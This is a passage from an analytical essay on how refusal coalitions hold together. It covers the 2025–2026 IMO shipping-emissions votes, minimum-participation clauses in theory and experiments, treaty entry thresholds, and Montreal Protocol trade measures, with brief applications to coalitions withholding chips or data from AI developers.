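### The shipping vote of October 2025

A large group of states recently came under outside pressure over the Net-Zero Framework, a plan drafted by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, to cut ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Ships that missed their targets would pay $100 or $380 per tonne of excess emissions, depending on how far they fell short. The states were agreeing to impose a charge, not to withhold anything, but an opponent could still deal with them one at a time, as it could with members of a refusal coalition.

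In April 2025 the framework won approval by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. The states met again in October to vote on adopting it formally. Before that meeting, the United States announced that supporters could face visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on their officials.

Diplomats also described private threats. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, reported the anonymous accounts of nine people who took part in the negotiations. By these accounts, American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be able to disembark at American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that the United States could bar them from entering. The nine said that American officials used the harshest language with small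 or poor countries that depend on the United States. The US government denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone, but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said he had spoken with officials in about 20 countries.

On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Kenya, which had approved the framework in April, voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained, as CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* noted. At least 14 of the 63 states that had voted for the framework in April did not vote against the delay. But 24 more delegations took part than in April, so some of the votes for delay may have come from states that had not taken a position before.

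The motion needed 54 of the 106 votes cast for or against, according to Lloyd's List, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. No single state was decisive, and the opponents had dozens of states from which to win the few votes they needed.

The reported American threats depended only on each country's own actions, so they were not conditional offers like Dal Bó's. They required little of the United States for a different reason, which is that a government has to carry out a threat only if it fails, whereas a buyer has to pay when its offer succeeds. A government that can credibly threaten a group's members may therefore break up the group with little loss to itself and without elaborate contracts.

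It is less clear how much the threats achieved. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they worried about import costs and how the IMO would share out the money. *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions* (University College London, 2025) calls US and Saudi pressure central but finds the causes hard to separate. Threats against small dependent states also cannot easily explain why China and India changed sides.

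Some of the support returned in the spring of 2026. At a session that ended on 1 May, 59 states accepted the original framework as the basis for further work. *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* (2026), from the same research group, counted five states that now backed the framework after voting for the delay, and ten that backed it after abstaining or taking no position. Only two had moved from opposing the delay to opposing the framework. These shifts suggest that many of the October votes reflected temporary pressure or doubts rather than a settled objection.

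Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026) reports that in late November the US delegation repeated that the framework had no path to adoption. The countermeasures the United States had announced in October 2025 reportedly remained an option. MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026), citing an account first reported by the Financial Times, says the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission said she had warned major flag states, where many of the world's ships are registered, of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal.

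The IMO's rules help explain why flag states are worth pressuring. Under the usual procedure, an adopted amendment takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object. LISCR's *MEPC ES 2 meeting summary* also describes an alternative that delegates debated in October 2025, which would require two-thirds of the parties, with half of the tonnage, to explicitly accept an amendment. Under either procedure, a few large registries could count for more than many small islands. Under the alternative, those registries could block an amendment by doing nothing.

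The adoption meeting did not resume in December 2026 as planned. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that member states were looking for a compromise and that forcing a decision could complicate later work (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The states agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than originally planned.

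The outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces two tiers of targets with one for now and leaves the level of the new targets open. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in decarbonisation projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. Most parties still supported the original framework, but its opponents had obtained a delay and a weaker draft without having to defeat it in a vote on adoption.

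## What does a minimum-participation clause fix, and what does it leave open?

A minimum-participation clause is the cheapest of the four devices, because a group can adopt it without money. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites a 2001 analysis by Rutz which found that nearly all environmental treaties include one.

### Seven signatures or ten

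In the ten-person example, refusing costs 20 and success brings everyone 100. Suppose the ten circulate a pledge to refuse that takes effect only if seven people sign. Like a refund, this protects signers from losing 20 when too few others join, but anyone who expects seven others to sign still does better by staying out. If all ten behave alike and cannot see one another's choices, each signs with a probability of about 80%, and the pledge still gets fewer than seven signatures about 13% of the time.

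The pledge works better if people sign in public, one after another. Once three people have declined, each of the other seven can see that the pledge will fail without her, so all seven sign. But people then compete to be among the first three to decline.

If the clause requires all ten signatures, signing can't make anyone worse off. A signer gains 80 if the other nine sign, and nothing changes if they don't. So nobody needs to be 84% confident in each of the others, as they would for a refusal by all ten without the clause.

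| | Clause set at seven | Clause set at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Seven people | All ten |
| Who free-rides | Three people | Nobody |
| Each signer gets | 80 | 80 |
| Each of the others gets | 100 | – |
| Total for the ten | 860 | 800 |
| People a buyer must keep from signing | Four | One |
| Cost to the buyer with plain offers | Just over 320 | Just over 80 |

The three extra signatures cost the group 60 without making the refusal more effective. In return, everyone is treated alike and nobody has to argue about who sits out. The more serious problem is that a buyer can now block the whole agreement by paying one person slightly more than 80.

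Neither version protects against conditional offers. If someone else has sold, the clause raises a loyal signer's payoff from −20 to 0, but even a token payment is better than 0.

### If the other nine would go ahead anyway

The price of 80 holds only if the nine who were not bought respect their own rule. Nine refusers are more than enough, so each of them would lose 80 by letting the pledge lapse. They would do better to lower the minimum from ten to nine and sign again. A buyer who expects this will not pay to keep just one person out, and will again have to keep out four.

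But the members can foresee this too. Anyone who expects the others to go ahead without her can decline to sign and still collect 100, without taking money from anybody. Others can do the same until only seven members are left and the refusal would fail if any one of them left. So if the members would drop the clause, it is hard to break up the group by paying people to leave, but the clause no longer deters free-riding.

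If all ten must consent to any amendment, the clause is hard to change and nobody can free-ride, but one sale is again enough to stop the agreement.

The nine could also bid against the buyer. They stand to lose 720 between them, so they can afford to offer the tenth person far more than 80 for her signature. This may save the agreement, but it rewards her for holding out. If people expect the last signer to be paid, everyone has a reason to sign late.

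### Why would countries vote for one?

Countries that plan to free-ride on a treaty by not signing it may still agree to a minimum-participation rule, even though the rule is meant to deter free-riding. This result comes from the model in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003). In the model, countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies, such as how much to cut emissions. Each country works backwards from the last stage. The model predicts that only some countries will join and that the minimum will hold their coalition together.

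In the earlier example with 20 people, each refusal brings everyone 1 and takes 3.5 from the refuser. Without a clause, the stable coalition has four members, and each outsider gets 4. If the clause requires 16 signatures and 16 people sign, each signer gets 12.5 and each outsider gets 16. Someone sure of staying out gets four times what they would get without the clause, because twelve more people refuse.

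People who do not yet know whether they will sign can compare average payoffs. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, assume that each person's chance of ending up a signer equals the share of signers in the group. With the 20 people, the expected payoff is 0.825 times the required number of signers, so everyone votes for 20. With the ten people and their threshold of seven, the expected payoff is 86 if the clause requires seven signers and 80 if it requires ten, so everyone votes for seven. McEvoy and colleagues prove that purely self-interested players will choose whichever number is best for the group, and that a coalition of that size will then form.

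That proof relies heavily on two assumptions. First, McEvoy and colleagues consider only outcomes in which each player would do strictly worse by changing course. This excludes the outcome in which nobody signs, which is an equilibrium with or without a clause. Second, they assume that the number is final once the group has voted for it.

### What people do in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested the theory on 72 people in groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. Each person could keep 10 or contribute it, and each contribution gave every member 4.5 on average. For half the groups, every contribution counted, so each member would earn 27 if all six contributed and 10 if nobody did. For the other half, contributions after the third added nothing, so three contributors would earn 13.5 each and the other three members 23.5 each.

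In each round, the group first voted on how many members the coalition needed. They could see one another's votes and change their own for a minute, and the most popular number won. They then had another minute to join or decline, and could see how many others had done so. If enough people joined, they had to contribute.

| | All six contributions count | Only three contributions count |
|---|---|---|
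| Rounds in which the group chose the best number | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Coalition formed when it had | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Share of maximum earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The percentages in the last row overstate how well the second set of groups did, because those groups would have earned 54% of the maximum by doing nothing. They captured about a third of the possible gain over doing nothing, compared with about four-fifths in the groups that needed everyone to take part.

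Most of the failures in the second set were deliberate. In 29 of the 31 rounds in which a three-person coalition was allowed but did not form, the person who blocked it had voted for a minimum of three or more, and in 18 of those rounds for exactly three. Blocking reduced that person's payoff by 3.5 and the payoff of each of the three who had already declined by 13.5. These groups also chose a minimum of six in 31 rounds, although that would waste half of the contributions.

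McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to dislike of inequality, using a model by Fehr and Schmidt. In the model, a person values an outcome at her own earnings minus some multiple of the average amount by which the others out-earn her. In a three-person coalition, three of the other five people earn 10 more than a member does, which averages 6 across all five. Joining is worse than blocking for anyone whose multiple is above about 0.58.

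By the same calculation, a signer among the ten people would need a multiple above 12 before she blocked, because blocking would lose her 80 and the others out-earn her by an average of only 6.7. Resentment of free-riders should therefore threaten a refusal mainly when the refusers gain little from it. Some people in the experiment may also have blocked a coalition strategically, to make others take a turn at contributing, since the same six people met for 20 rounds. The percentages are rough because each version of the game had only three groups.

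Gerber and colleagues studied whether a less demanding clause is easier to satisfy. Their 196 participants, mostly students in Hamburg, played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each person had 20 units, and every unit contributed paid each of the four members 0.4. If all four joined, each earned 32. If three did and the fourth gave nothing, the three earned 24 each and the fourth earned 44. In some groups, all four members had to join for the agreement to take effect, and in others at least three did. A third set of groups started with a minimum of four and, if that failed, could try again with a minimum of three.

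| Rule | Four joined | Three joined | No coalition | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four required | 57% | – | 43% | 13.6 |
| Three required | 9% | 35% | 56% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 35% | 18% | 47% | 12.4 |

Lowering the requirement to three did not produce more coalitions, and those that formed were smaller. People were less willing to join when the agreement could go ahead without them.

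The third rule is a mild version of a clause that members would drop. As theory suggests, people who knew about the second chance formed full coalitions less often, although the evidence for this difference is weak. Average contributions were not significantly lower than under the strict rule. So knowing about the fallback did some damage, but much less than starting with the lower number. Groups whose first attempt failed were also less likely to form a coalition at the second attempt than groups that had needed only three members from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that people took the first failure as a sign that somebody meant to free-ride.

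Under the strict rule, nobody could lose by joining, yet 43% of attempts failed. If each of four people joins independently 87% of the time, all four join 57% of the time. At that rate, all members of a group of ten would join only about a quarter of the time. McEvoy and colleagues saw a 95% success rate when their groups had voted to require all six members. Those groups had chosen the rule themselves and could watch one another join, while the students in Hamburg decided simultaneously. A refusal coalition that requires everyone to join should probably let members see each signature as it is added.

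The experiment in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2009) had less encouraging results. People had only one attempt, and groups often failed to coordinate. Thresholds imposed by the experimenter were ineffective at best and often did harm, regardless of their level or how much of their contribution people got back if the group fell short.

In the first two experiments, the software collected the contributions once a coalition had formed, so the results show how a clause affects joining but not whether members would keep their word afterwards.

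### Members who are not alike

A clause that requires only a certain number of members treats them all as interchangeable. In some groups, McEvoy and colleagues introduced a small difference between members by giving three people a return of 5 per contribution and the other three a return of 4. Groups with unequal returns did a little worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Larger differences in power can affect the rule itself. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) finds that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power may obtain a rule that lets it stay out. In the example with 20 people, each gets 16.5 if all 20 must sign. If 19 are enough, the one left out gets 19, so everyone would prefer a threshold of 19 if they could be sure of being the one left out.

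By contrast, a survey of climate negotiators in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour high membership requirements. These countries are unlikely to win an exemption, and a high requirement makes it harder for large countries to leave them with the burden.

### Four entry clauses

Treaty drafters can count states, weigh them or name them, and the choice determines who can hold the others up.

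| Treaty | Needed before it binds anyone | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | 1996 | Not yet |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 2015 | November 2016 |
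| High Seas Treaty | 60 ratifications, by any states | 2023 | January 2026 |

The Kyoto clause's 55% emissions threshold counted only industrialised countries, a detail that accounts often omit. This gave Russia its bargaining power after the United States, which had produced about 36% of the group's emissions, rejected the protocol in 2001. The remaining countries accounted for about 64%, including Russia's 17%, so the others could not reach 55% without Russia. They could have done so if the United States had stayed.

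Later in 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its managed forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November. It might have ratified for less, because its emissions had fallen so far when Soviet industry collapsed that it expected to have spare permits to sell. Still, Russia behaved as the model predicts a hold-out will, except that the inducements came from the coalition rather than its opponents.

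Under the Paris Agreement's clause, no single country could have blocked the agreement from taking effect. China and the United States accounted for about 20% and 18% of global emissions in the figures used for the count, so the rest of the world could have reached the 55% threshold even if both had stayed out. The agreement took effect less than eleven months after its adoption. The clause only partly explains this speed, because each country sets its own target under the agreement, so joining committed governments to relatively little.

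The test-ban treaty is a collective refusal by states to carry out nuclear explosions. It names 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and it cannot take effect until all of them ratify. Nine have yet to do so or have withdrawn. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is therefore not in force, although more than 170 other states have ratified it.

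The treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, so it would not enter into force even if one of those states ratified tomorrow. Each can therefore stay out without being the only obstacle. A clause that names every important state is meant to give each of them a reason to join, but this works only when nearly all the others already have. The states that wanted the ban have not rewritten the clause, perhaps because a treaty without the main nuclear powers would be worth much less to them. Even without the treaty in force, countries have mostly refused to test. For more than two decades after 1998, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test.

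A requirement for full participation doesn't always lead to deadlock. McEvoy and colleagues mention the convention that protects the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic, which all 13 parties had to ratify. It opened for signature in 1992 and came into force in 1998. The parties were neighbouring countries, most of which already cooperated under earlier agreements on the same waters.

The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life outside national waters, could enter into force once any 60 states joined, so no single state could block it. But those 60 could all have been countries without distant-water fishing fleets, so a cautious government had no assurance from the clause that the important fleets would be covered. A coalition withholding chips from an AI developer would have the same problem if it counted companies regardless of how many chips each makes.

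### Coming into force and staying in force

All four clauses are entry thresholds, which determine when an agreement starts but don't govern what happens if members leave afterwards. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

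The clause is less effective at holding a coalition together if signers can leave after the agreement takes effect. Suppose the 20 people adopt a clause requiring all 20 signatures. Before the agreement takes effect, anyone who refuses to sign reduces everyone's payoff to 0, including her own. Once all 20 have signed and the agreement is in force, it no longer depends on her participation, so she can leave while the other 19 remain bound, and her payoff rises from 16.5 to 19.

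A continuing threshold would end the agreement if membership fell below a stated number. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* describes such provisions as exceptions to the general rule and gives the example of the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which would lapse if withdrawals left it with fewer than six parties. The Genocide Convention would lapse with fewer than sixteen, under Article XV of the text on the United Nations website. It has more than 150 parties, so well over a hundred could leave before the provision took effect. Thresholds this low end a treaty that its members have already abandoned, and give no individual member a reason to stay.

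The test-ban treaty might work differently. Helfer quotes a legal commentary which assumes that the treaty would end if one of its 44 required states joined and later withdrew. If that is right, each of them would remain decisive for as long as the treaty lasted, and an opponent would need to persuade only one to withdraw.

A higher continuing threshold is open to Barrett's objection to the grim strategy, that members would rather start again than carry out the threat. If all 20 people were refusing and had to stop as soon as one of them left, the other 19 would each give up 15.5. The highest threshold that avoids this problem is the one at which the remaining members would stop anyway if one left. In this example it is four, the size of the stable coalition without any clause. For the group of ten it is seven, because six refusers achieve nothing.

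A coalition can allow time to replace members who leave before the agreement ends. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic ends only if it has fewer than five parties for twelve months in a row. If the ten people set a continuing threshold of seven with a similar delay, the three bystanders would have time to replace a member who had sold. Each would prefer one of the other two to step in, but all three would lose 100 if nobody did. A buyer who expected them to find a replacement would again have to keep four people out.

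## Did trade measures make the Montreal Protocol hold?

An entry threshold stops working once an agreement is in force, but a non-party trade measure can keep working because a state that leaves becomes an outsider and loses trade. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, whose members agreed to reduce, and later to give up, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Emissions of the chemicals had already fallen by more than 95% when *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compared the protocol with the much less successful Kyoto treaty.

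The trade measures probably helped bring in countries that depended on exports. But they were one inducement among several, and nobody has managed to measure how much each contributed.

### The problem in 1987

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. A few large companies dominated production, led by DuPont in the United States and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, but a wide range of businesses used them. American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and the goods and services involving them were worth $28 billion, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

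CFCs were cheap to make and did the same damage wherever anyone released them. If only some countries limited production, companies could build plants elsewhere and ship the chemicals back. The country that took in those plants would gain an industry and still share in whatever protection the others achieved. DuPont warned that production would move in this way unless nearly every country joined. Something similar had already happened after the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when Europe overtook it as the largest source of emissions.

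Poorer countries used few CFCs, but their consumption was growing. India and China had nearly 40% of the world's people, and if their citizens bought refrigerators that ran on CFCs, cuts in rich countries would eventually make little difference.

### What Article 4 does

Article 4 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricts members' trade with non-members. For the CFCs and halons (fire-extinguishing chemicals) that the treaty covered from the start, the restrictions came in stages:

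| Trade with non-members | What members did |
|---|---|
| Importing the chemicals | Banned it from January 1990 |
| Exporting the chemicals | Banned it from January 1993 |
| Importing products that contain them | Banned it by May 1993 |
| Importing products made with them but not containing them | Considered a ban and decided against it |

The import ban closed members' markets to anyone who set up a CFC plant outside the treaty, and the export ban cut outsiders off from members' supplies. Originally, only developing members had to stop exporting to non-members. Industrialised members could still export to them, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, which the treaty counts as production plus imports minus exports. A country allowed to consume 1,000 tonnes that sold 100 tonnes to an outsider would have had only 900 left for use at home.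 Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join. Later amendments banned all members from exporting to non-members.

Members drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. A member that formally objected to the list did not have to apply it.

Trade in products made with CFCs was harder to restrict, because these products ranged from electronics to frozen food. In 1993 the treaty's expert panel reported that inspectors could find traces in some goods only at great expense and could not find them at all in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Members dropped the idea of restricting this trade, though they could still revive it.

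Article 4 also requires members to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and forbids new subsidies for exporting equipment that would help produce CFCs. Equipment for recycling or replacing CFCs is exempt.

A non-member can escape the trade bans if a meeting of the members finds that it obeys the treaty's limits and has supplied the data to prove it. The bans therefore fall on countries that keep using the chemicals, and a country that merely declines to sign can avoid them. When the members add a chemical to the treaty, any member that has not accepted the limits on it counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, and so risks a new trade ban.

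A member may withdraw, with a year's notice, once it has been bound by the first limits for four years. It would then face the same trade bans as a country that had never joined.

### A slow start

Article 16 required at least eleven ratifications before the treaty could take effect, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. In the OECD's figures for 20 countries and regions, the United States accounted for about 32% of consumption that year and the European Community about 30%. Together they could have blocked the treaty, but each was just short of the share needed to block it alone if all the others had joined. The consumption requirement also meant that trade with members would be worth having from the first day. The treaty took effect on schedule in January 1989.

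Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until after a 1990 meeting in London. By late 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 states still outside had a combined population of only about 120 million. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) gives the average time countries took to ratify the original treaty and the first two amendments that added chemicals.

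| | Ratifications by late 1997 | Average years to ratify, developed countries | Average years to ratify, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol (1987) | 163 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| London Amendment (1990) | 116 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Copenhagen Amendment (1992) | 72 | 5.4 | 7.9 |

The import ban began less than three years after the treaty was signed, so the average developing country was exposed to it for several years before joining. The ban was probably a minor worry for a country that made no CFCs and exported few products containing them.

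### Trade, money or self-interest?

Negotiators later disagreed about what the trade measures were for. Some thought the main aim was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others thought the measures were meant to stop factories from moving, and that wider membership was a side effect.

Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the trade measures' aims of encouraging participation and keeping production from moving abroad support each other. Cutting off trade usually hurts the country that does it, so outsiders may not believe the threat. They could believe this one because members that let production move abroad would have paid for cuts that achieved little. Barrett credits the trade measures with deterring countries from staying out, but notes that a threat that works never has to be carried out, which makes its effect hard to see in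 the record.

South Korea is the best evidence for this view. Its CFC industry supplied 36% of domestic consumption in 1989 and 52% a year later, so the country could probably have done without imports. The first estimates of the cost of switching away from CFCs were far above the aid it could expect. But Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, largely to countries that might one day refuse goods made with CFCs. It joined the Protocol in 1992. A year later, the members concluded that a ban on such goods wouldn't work. If Korea joined to protect its electronics exports, it was responding to a threat that the members turned out to be unable to carry out.

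India and China said they would join only if rich countries helped to pay for the change. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' agreed extra costs. Its budget for 1991–93 was $160 million, plus $80 million once India and China joined, and it received more than $1 billion for the following six years. Membership rose quickly after the fund was agreed. The OECD study concludes that nobody can separate the fund's influence from that of the trade measures, but it suggests that the money first brought in the largest developing countries, and that the shrinking market outside the treaty then gave almost everyone else a reason to follow.

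Barrett argues that the payments to poor countries created a second cooperation problem, since rich countries had to keep one another paying. The payments also made the trade threat fairer, because it is hard to justify punishing a poor country for refusing to help solve a problem it did little to cause, at a cost it cannot afford.

Developing countries with low consumption also got ten extra years to comply, so membership required little of them at first. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. But in the later record, Lundberg and colleagues find that developing countries were, on average, cutting their use before their limits took effect.

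For the United States, neither trade measures nor money explains much. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the treaty would be worth to Americans, mainly by valuing the deaths from skin cancer it would prevent up to 2165. Sunstein reproduces the figures, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
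| All parties carry out the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The estimated benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so they would have exceeded the costs even if the agency had greatly overestimated them. It may have had an interest in producing large numbers, and any estimate that runs to 2165 is shaky. In the earlier models' terms, the United States was a member that would have refused even without a coalition.

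But American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The same analysis projected ozone losses of 15.7% by 2050 if nobody acted and 10.4% if only the United States did. By 2100 the losses would be 50% and 49%, because other countries' emissions would have overwhelmed the American cuts. With the treaty, the projected loss in 2100 was 1.2%. So the United States had a strong reason to want other countries to join, but several were reluctant. The United States proposed a 95% cut, the European Community wanted only a freeze, and they settled on 50%.

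The chemical companies' interests changed too. DuPont's CFCs had come off patent and were no longer very profitable, as Inside Climate News explains in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, and the company stood to earn more from replacements. In 1986 it announced that, given the right incentives, substitutes could be on the market in volume within about five years. ICI, whose influence had helped lead the British government to oppose strict controls, also came to see a commercial opportunity.

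I think trade measures and the companies' interest in selling substitutes are compatible explanations, though they are often presented as rivals. Substitutes cost more than CFCs at first, so they would sell worldwide only if customers could not buy CFCs from a country outside the treaty. The import ban protected the companies' new market, and their support made the treaty easier to pass.

Substitutes also turned out cheaper than industry had predicted, so the coalition needed little to hold it together. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its electronics production to need less cleaning. Developed countries had first agreed to halve CFC production by 1998, but they phased it out by the end of 1995, apart from a few exempted uses and supplies for developing countries.

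### What the statistics can separate

Cuts made before the treaty took effect are some evidence that countries acted out of self-interest. Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in how far countries reduced CFC emissions in the late 1980s. This pattern was consistent with countries acting on their own. Sunstein cautions that governments and companies could see the treaty coming, so some of these early cuts may have been preparations for it.

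Other researchers have studied the decision to ratify. Each new member should make joining more attractive to the rest if trade measures matter, but less attractive if free-riding matters more. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models every government as deciding in each period whether to join, and uses ratification dates to estimate whether new members encourage or discourage others from joining, and how strongly.

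Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested whether countries influenced one another's decisions to ratify the protocol, using a correlated probit, a statistical model of yes-or-no choices in which one country's choice can depend on another's. They rejected free-riding as a motive for failing to ratify and found little sign that countries followed their largest trading partners. They concluded that most countries had acted without regard to what others did.

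That result counts against the trade explanation, but less than it may seem to. Once the United States, the European Community and Japan had joined, every exporter faced much the same threat. A test that compares countries by what their own main partners did could easily miss a pressure on nearly all of them. The absence of free-riding is also ambiguous, since one would see it whether countries had never been tempted or the trade measures had removed the temptation.

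Lundberg and colleagues studied a different kind of trade pressure, regional trade agreements. At least 44 of these require their members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the protocol. Using two statistical methods, they found that each trade agreement a country had joined was associated with a 36–45% higher chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year, and each ozone clause with a further 22–30%. For the Copenhagen Amendment, the ranges were 14–33% and 34–180%. The first of these clauses took effect only in 1994, so they could have influenced only countries that were slow to ratify. One of the methods allows for permanent differences between countries, but neither can fully rule out that governments opening up to the world sign more agreements of every kind.

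The clauses also seem to have affected CFC consumption. After signing a trade agreement without an ozone clause, countries consumed more CFCs relative to their limits, though on average they stayed within them. Agreements with a clause showed no such increase. Whether a country could enforce the clause through the agreement's dispute settlement procedure made no difference for CFCs. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that most countries were comfortably within their limits anyway, and that the protocol already bound them.

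### Members who cheat

Article 4 penalises countries for being outside the treaty, but it does nothing about members that break the rules or smugglers who operate in member countries.

Smuggling grew as rich countries closed their CFC plants. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still wanted the chemicals, and developing countries could still make them legally. Trade in recycled CFCs was also legal, so smugglers could label newly made CFCs as recycled. The OECD study cites an estimate that 20,000 tonnes were smuggled a year and a remark that, for a time, only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami. In 1997 members agreed to require licences for imports and exports. They rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with members that did not set up a licensing system.

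In the 1990s, Russia told the other members that it could not meet its deadlines. The official response was mild and mostly recommended financial help. Barrett points out that the other members also threatened, more implicitly than explicitly, to restrict Russia's trade, and he thinks the threat worked. But Russia was being offered help at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of the help, as it is for the treaty as a whole.

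The most serious known breach came after the treaty had become universal. Lundberg and colleagues cite atmospheric research from 2019 indicating that CFC-11 production had increased in China, where it should have ended by 2010. Scientists discovered this unreported production by measuring the air, and global emissions fell again soon after they drew attention to it. The members can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its trading privileges, but as of 2022 they had never done so.

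### A trade ban that starts in 2033

In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These chemicals replaced CFCs in many uses and don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in 2019, but its ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined it doesn't start until 2033.

More than 160 states have joined, most of them about a decade before the ban would affect their trade if they stayed out. This suggests trade measures matter less now than they did for Korea in 1992. The ban may still have some influence, because a company that builds an air-conditioner factory today will want to export from it after 2033. But governments were also joining an established treaty with its own fund and a good record, which no new coalition can offer.

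### What a refusal coalition would have to reproduce

The ozone treaty's members controlled markets and supplies that outsiders needed. A coalition of governments or chip makers might have similar control, but a few thousand writers withholding their work from AI developers would not. The members also had their own reasons to shut outsiders out, since cheap foreign CFCs would have undercut the substitutes. A chip maker that has given up sales to AI developers might also be glad if a rival that still sells to them lost its suppliers. A publisher has less to gain from boycotting another publisher that has licensed its archive to AI developers.

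Enforcement also depended on whether inspectors could detect the use of CFCs. They could identify a refrigerator containing CFCs but not a circuit board cleaned with them. Similarly, chips are easier to inspect than finished AI models, because chips are physical goods that cross borders, while it may be impossible to tell whose data went into a model.

A coalition would also need money, at least to bring in members who could not afford to refuse. A large member willing to refuse alone would help, as would a substitute for the business that members were giving up.

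The hardest condition to reproduce is that no one set out to pay countries to stay outside the ozone treaty. The companies with the most to lose from it found that they could profit from it instead. An AI developer facing a refusal would have strong reason to pay countries not to join, and the ozone treaty's trade measures were never tested against such payments.

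## When does excluding non-members keep a coalition together?

If a coalition can punish a defector only by ending its refusal, the punishment gives the other side what it wants. If the members can cut the defector off from something else, they can punish it and keep refusing. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) calls this an external penalty. For example, members of a whale-protection treaty could tax imports from a country that kept whaling.

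In Barrett's 1997 model, a threat to stop trading with non-members works only if enough countries have joined for exclusion to hurt and the members would carry out the threat. Barrett wrote in 1999 that, under such penalties, each country would still rather leave the effort to others, but once a significant number have joined, every country prefers to be a member.

### Two stable outcomes

In the ten-person example, each person who refuses loses 20, and everyone gains 100 if at least seven refuse. Suppose the ten also do business with one another, and refusers stop dealing with outsiders, the people who don't refuse. An outsider loses 15 for each refuser who excludes them, while the refuser, for now, loses nothing by doing so.

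| Others refusing | A refuser gets | An outsider gets without exclusion | An outsider gets with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
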